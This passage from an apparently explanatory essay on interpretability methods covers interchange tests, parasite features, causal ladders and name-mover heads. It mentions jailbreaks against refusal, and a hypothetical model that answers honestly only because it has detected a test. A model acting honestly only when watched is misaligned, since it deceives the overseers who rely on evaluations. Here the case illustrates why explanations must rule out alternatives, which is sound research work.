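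The IOI experiment supports this reply. The non-linear maps worked on new prompts that used familiar names, but when Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, interchange accuracy was low. Testing a map on inputs unlike those it was trained on can therefore expose one that has learned the task by itself. But if we accept this reply, interchange accuracy alone is not enough to establish whether an algorithm explains a behaviour. Researchers also have to decide how different the new inputs should be, which depends on how general a claim they are making.

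### Linear maps can be wrong too

Restricting the map to linear functions reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a rule that no competent English speaker follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. A language model has one direction that separates "man" from "woman" and another that changes "is" to "are", but it doesn't use the first to set the second. A linear map can still combine the two directions into one coordinate, which the paper calls a parasite feature, so that swapping the subject's gender changes the verb. This resembles the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described, except that here the model may use both directions for other purposes.

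The same thing seems to happen with the carry in two-digit addition. Llama 3.1 8B gets 99.1% of these sums right, but earlier work using rotations couldn't find the carry variable in it. Sutter and colleagues used a slightly more flexible linear map, which rotates the activation and then transforms two of the new coordinates. When they used this map to swap the carry at layer 20, the answers changed as expected from the algorithm.

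Three further results suggest that the model doesn't use what they found:

- Within the two coordinates, one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without, but moving along a perpendicular direction is what changed the answer by 10. In a test on ordinary agreement between subject and verb, the two directions weren't perpendicular.
- Removing both coordinates left accuracy at 98.8%, compared with 99.1% after removing two random ones.
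- The same kind of map could use the carry to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no method of addition requires.

The last result matters most, because if a procedure can find variables that make no sense, finding a sensible one is weak evidence. The removal result is less conclusive because, as the authors acknowledge, later components may have compensated. But it shows why the criteria work better together, since the supposed carry variable passes the interchange test but has a necessity close to zero.

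Nils Palumbo and colleagues (2025) propose a set of axioms for testing a description of a network one step at a time. They borrow the idea from program analysis, where a simplified description of a program must stay approximately true to what the program does. Two of the axioms require the description to predict the network's internal states, and two require that it can stand in for the network without changing the output. In each pair, one axiom tests a single component and the other tests everything up to that point. Testing both helps because a description can be nearly right about every component while the small errors add up. For the carry, researchers would check that they can read $c$ correctly from the activation, and that the model still gives the right answer when they compute $c$ themselves and replace the activation with a typical one for that value.

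### Matching the claim to the evidence

A different kind of proposal restricts what researchers may conclude from their experiments, without changing the experiments. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which arranges causal questions on three rungs. Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one. The paper's example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round refusal.

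| Rung | Question | What an answer doesn't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do activations at this layer predict refusal? | That this layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing these activations change how often the model refuses? | That this is the only mechanism, or that it works on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | Would this particular jailbreak have failed if the activations had been different? | That the same change would work on other prompts |

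Joshi and colleagues think that researchers often claim more than their evidence allows. For instance, a feature's written label may predict which texts activate it, but researchers tend to treat this association as evidence that the label is the concept the feature stands for. Ablating a circuit is an intervention, so it supports the claim that the circuit affects the behaviour on the tested prompts, but not that the circuit is *the* mechanism.

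The ladder fits neural networks less neatly at its top rung, counterfactuals. In medicine, counterfactuals are hard to check because nobody can give the same patient a drug and also withhold it. With a model, a researcher can run the same prompt with and without an edit, and so directly test what the edit would have done to the answer. Joshi and colleagues say that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This is more plausible for claims about concepts, such as whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful, because testing them requires knowing which change in the activations amounts to recognising harm.

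They also use the idea of *identifiability*, which is whether the evidence singles out one answer. If an earlier layer influences both the activations and the refusals, the activations will predict refusal without causing it, and no amount of data of the same kind will reveal this. An intervention could. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want authors to state the assumptions that connect their evidence to their causal claim, as economists do. For activation patching, they name three:

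- the components under study account for all the causal routes to the behaviour
- patching doesn't activate a parallel route that is normally dormant
- the measure, such as the logit difference, reflects the behaviour in question

They would require researchers to list their assumptions in a numbered section, test each core assumption or state what would count against it, and discuss how the conclusions change if one fails. Their slogan is that validation is not identification. For example, a high faithfulness score validates a circuit but doesn't show that the circuit is the cause.

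Lin and Liu audited published papers to show that the practice is missing. One coder examined ten papers in detail. Two coders then independently classified 30 papers, and one author classified 20 of them again.

| | 10 papers | 30 papers | 20 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the coders had | Evidence from the main text | Title, abstract and publication details | Abstract |
| Dedicated section on assumptions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
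| Treats a validation score as causal support | 5, and 3 in part | 19 to 26, depending on the rule | 16 |

Lin and Liu say they chose the ten papers deliberately, so the counts don't estimate how common the problem is. They also warn that the counts in the last row depend on the coding rules. The two coders often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.26 for this question, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

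They consider the three zeros in the middle row their most robust finding, but two of them are very weak evidence. For those two, the coders had only abstracts, and a section on assumptions would appear in the main text. The stronger evidence comes from the ten papers examined in detail, none of which had such a section, although six discussed their assumptions in part.

A paper may also test its assumptions without having a section that lists them. Wang and colleagues tested whether the IOI circuit was complete and reported the cases where it failed, although Lin and Liu criticise them for not stating the assumption that the circuit includes every causal route. Those tests are more useful than a statement of the assumption. The proposal is still reasonable, because a list of assumptions takes little effort to write and helps readers see which tests to look for. Lin and Liu themselves worry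 that such sections could become a formality.

### What is an explanation for?

The criteria rest on the assumption that there is something to explain, which Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi defend. They argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. They define a mechanistic explanation as one that concerns the model itself and not just its outputs, refers to things that really exist in the network, describes how causes lead step by step to effects, and is falsifiable. They add that mechanistic interpretability depends on a conjecture they call explanatory optimism, which is roughly that people can understand what networks have learned.

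The best argument for this view is that networks can handle inputs that were not in their training data. There are about $8 \times 10^{19}$ pairs of ten-digit numbers, so a model that reliably adds them correctly can't have memorised the answers. It must contain some general procedure, and a correct description of that procedure would explain its success. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that, in small networks, the ability to generalise appears at about the time an algorithm replaces memorised answers. But a general procedure could consist of many overlapping rules of thumb, and a complete list of them might be accurate but too long for anyone to understand.

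Others ask only for prediction and control. Joshi and colleagues describe *pragmatic interpretability* as working towards measurable proxy goals instead of trying to explain behaviour from the model's internals. The argument is that most people want a safer or more useful model, and researchers can measure progress towards that directly. They can't easily measure progress towards understanding, and a persuasive but wrong account may go unnoticed for years. Incomplete knowledge of a mechanism has also already been useful. Joshi and colleagues mention that chess grandmasters have improved by studying concepts extracted from a model, and that steering vectors can make models refuse requests.

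The weakness of this approach is that a proxy supports conclusions only about situations similar to those tested. If steering makes a model refuse today's jailbreaks, that is a good reason to use it against those jailbreaks, but not to expect it to work on new ones. Joshi and colleagues think researchers can use causal analysis to state the conditions under which a success should carry over. An explanation is therefore most valuable when researchers can't directly test the behaviour they care about, for example because the situation is too rare or dangerous to create. When they can test it, the pragmatic approach seems right, and an explanation that improves neither prediction nor control adds little.

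The two sides also disagree less than they appear to. Geiger and colleagues hold that a good causal explanation lets us work out what would happen if things were different, and that it should help us predict new behaviour. On that view, we recognise an explanation by the prediction and control it allows, and the dispute is mainly about how far these must extend beyond the tested cases.

### Must there be only one?

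Méloux and colleagues showed that several algorithms can fit a small network perfectly. Whether this is a problem depends on how the algorithms differ. Suppose a model's honest answers could be explained either by an aim to be accurate or by its having detected a test. These explanations predict opposite behaviour when no test is under way. The best reason to demand a unique explanation is that someone who accepts the first without ruling out the second has not reliably explained the honesty.

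But two accounts can both be true if they describe the same process in different detail. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, it can be correct to say that a program uses stochastic gradient descent, that it uses Adam (a version of that method), and that it uses Adam with a certain learning rate. If we insisted on a single explanation, we would have to reject two of these for no reason.

Joshi and colleagues suggest a position in between, in which evidence picks out an *equivalence class*, a set of explanations that we can't tell apart with our experiments. More varied experiments make the class smaller. They compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though only one is magnetised. The difference appears only when someone brings a magnet. Similarly, if positive reviews in a dataset are always about films and negative ones always about restaurants, no analysis of that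 dataset can separate sentiment from topic.

The most sensible standard seems to be that an explanation needn't be unique, but researchers should rule out the alternatives that would lead to a different prediction or decision. For addition, they should check whether a model computes a carry at all, because a model that had memorised two-digit sums would probably fail on longer ones. The order in which it computes the carry and adds the tens digits may not matter.

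### Grading one claim

Each criterion gives a different and more precise meaning to the claim "this head causes the model to name Mary", made about one of the three name movers in GPT-2 Small.

| Criterion | Experiment | Result that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Ablate the head on many IOI prompts | The margin for the right name barely changes |
| Sufficiency | Ablate everything except the head | The preference for the right name disappears |
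| Specificity | Ablate the head on other tasks, and ablate random heads for comparison | The other tasks suffer just as much |
| Causal scrubbing | Use the head's output from another sentence whose answer is "Mary" | The margin changes |
| Interchange | Use the head's output from a sentence whose answer is "Anna" | "Anna" gains no more than it does from a donor with a third name |
| Counterfactual | Run this one prompt again without the head | The model still answers "Mary" |
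| New prompts | Repeat the interchange with new names, sentence types and chat | The effect disappears |
| Stated assumptions | Repeat the ablation with the backup heads removed too, and with other replacement values | The conclusion changes with the method |

The claim that a single name mover head is necessary almost certainly fails, because other heads can back it up. Removing one name mover would rarely change the answer, so the counterfactual claim about a single prompt will usually fail too. Nor is the head sufficient, because it depends on signals from earlier heads.

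The results of a specificity test depend on which controls are used. The name movers copy almost any name they attend to, so ablating one should also affect other tasks in which the model has to repeat a name. The head could still be important to the IOI task, but "causes the model to name Mary" would be too narrow a description of what it does.

The evidence better supports the claim that the head copies the name it attends to, raising that name's score, and that other heads can do the same if it is missing. This claim predicts that the interchange will favour "Anna", though perhaps not by enough to change the answer, and that the head will favour "John" whenever it attends to that name instead. Prompts on which the head attended strongly to a name without raising its score would refute the claim.
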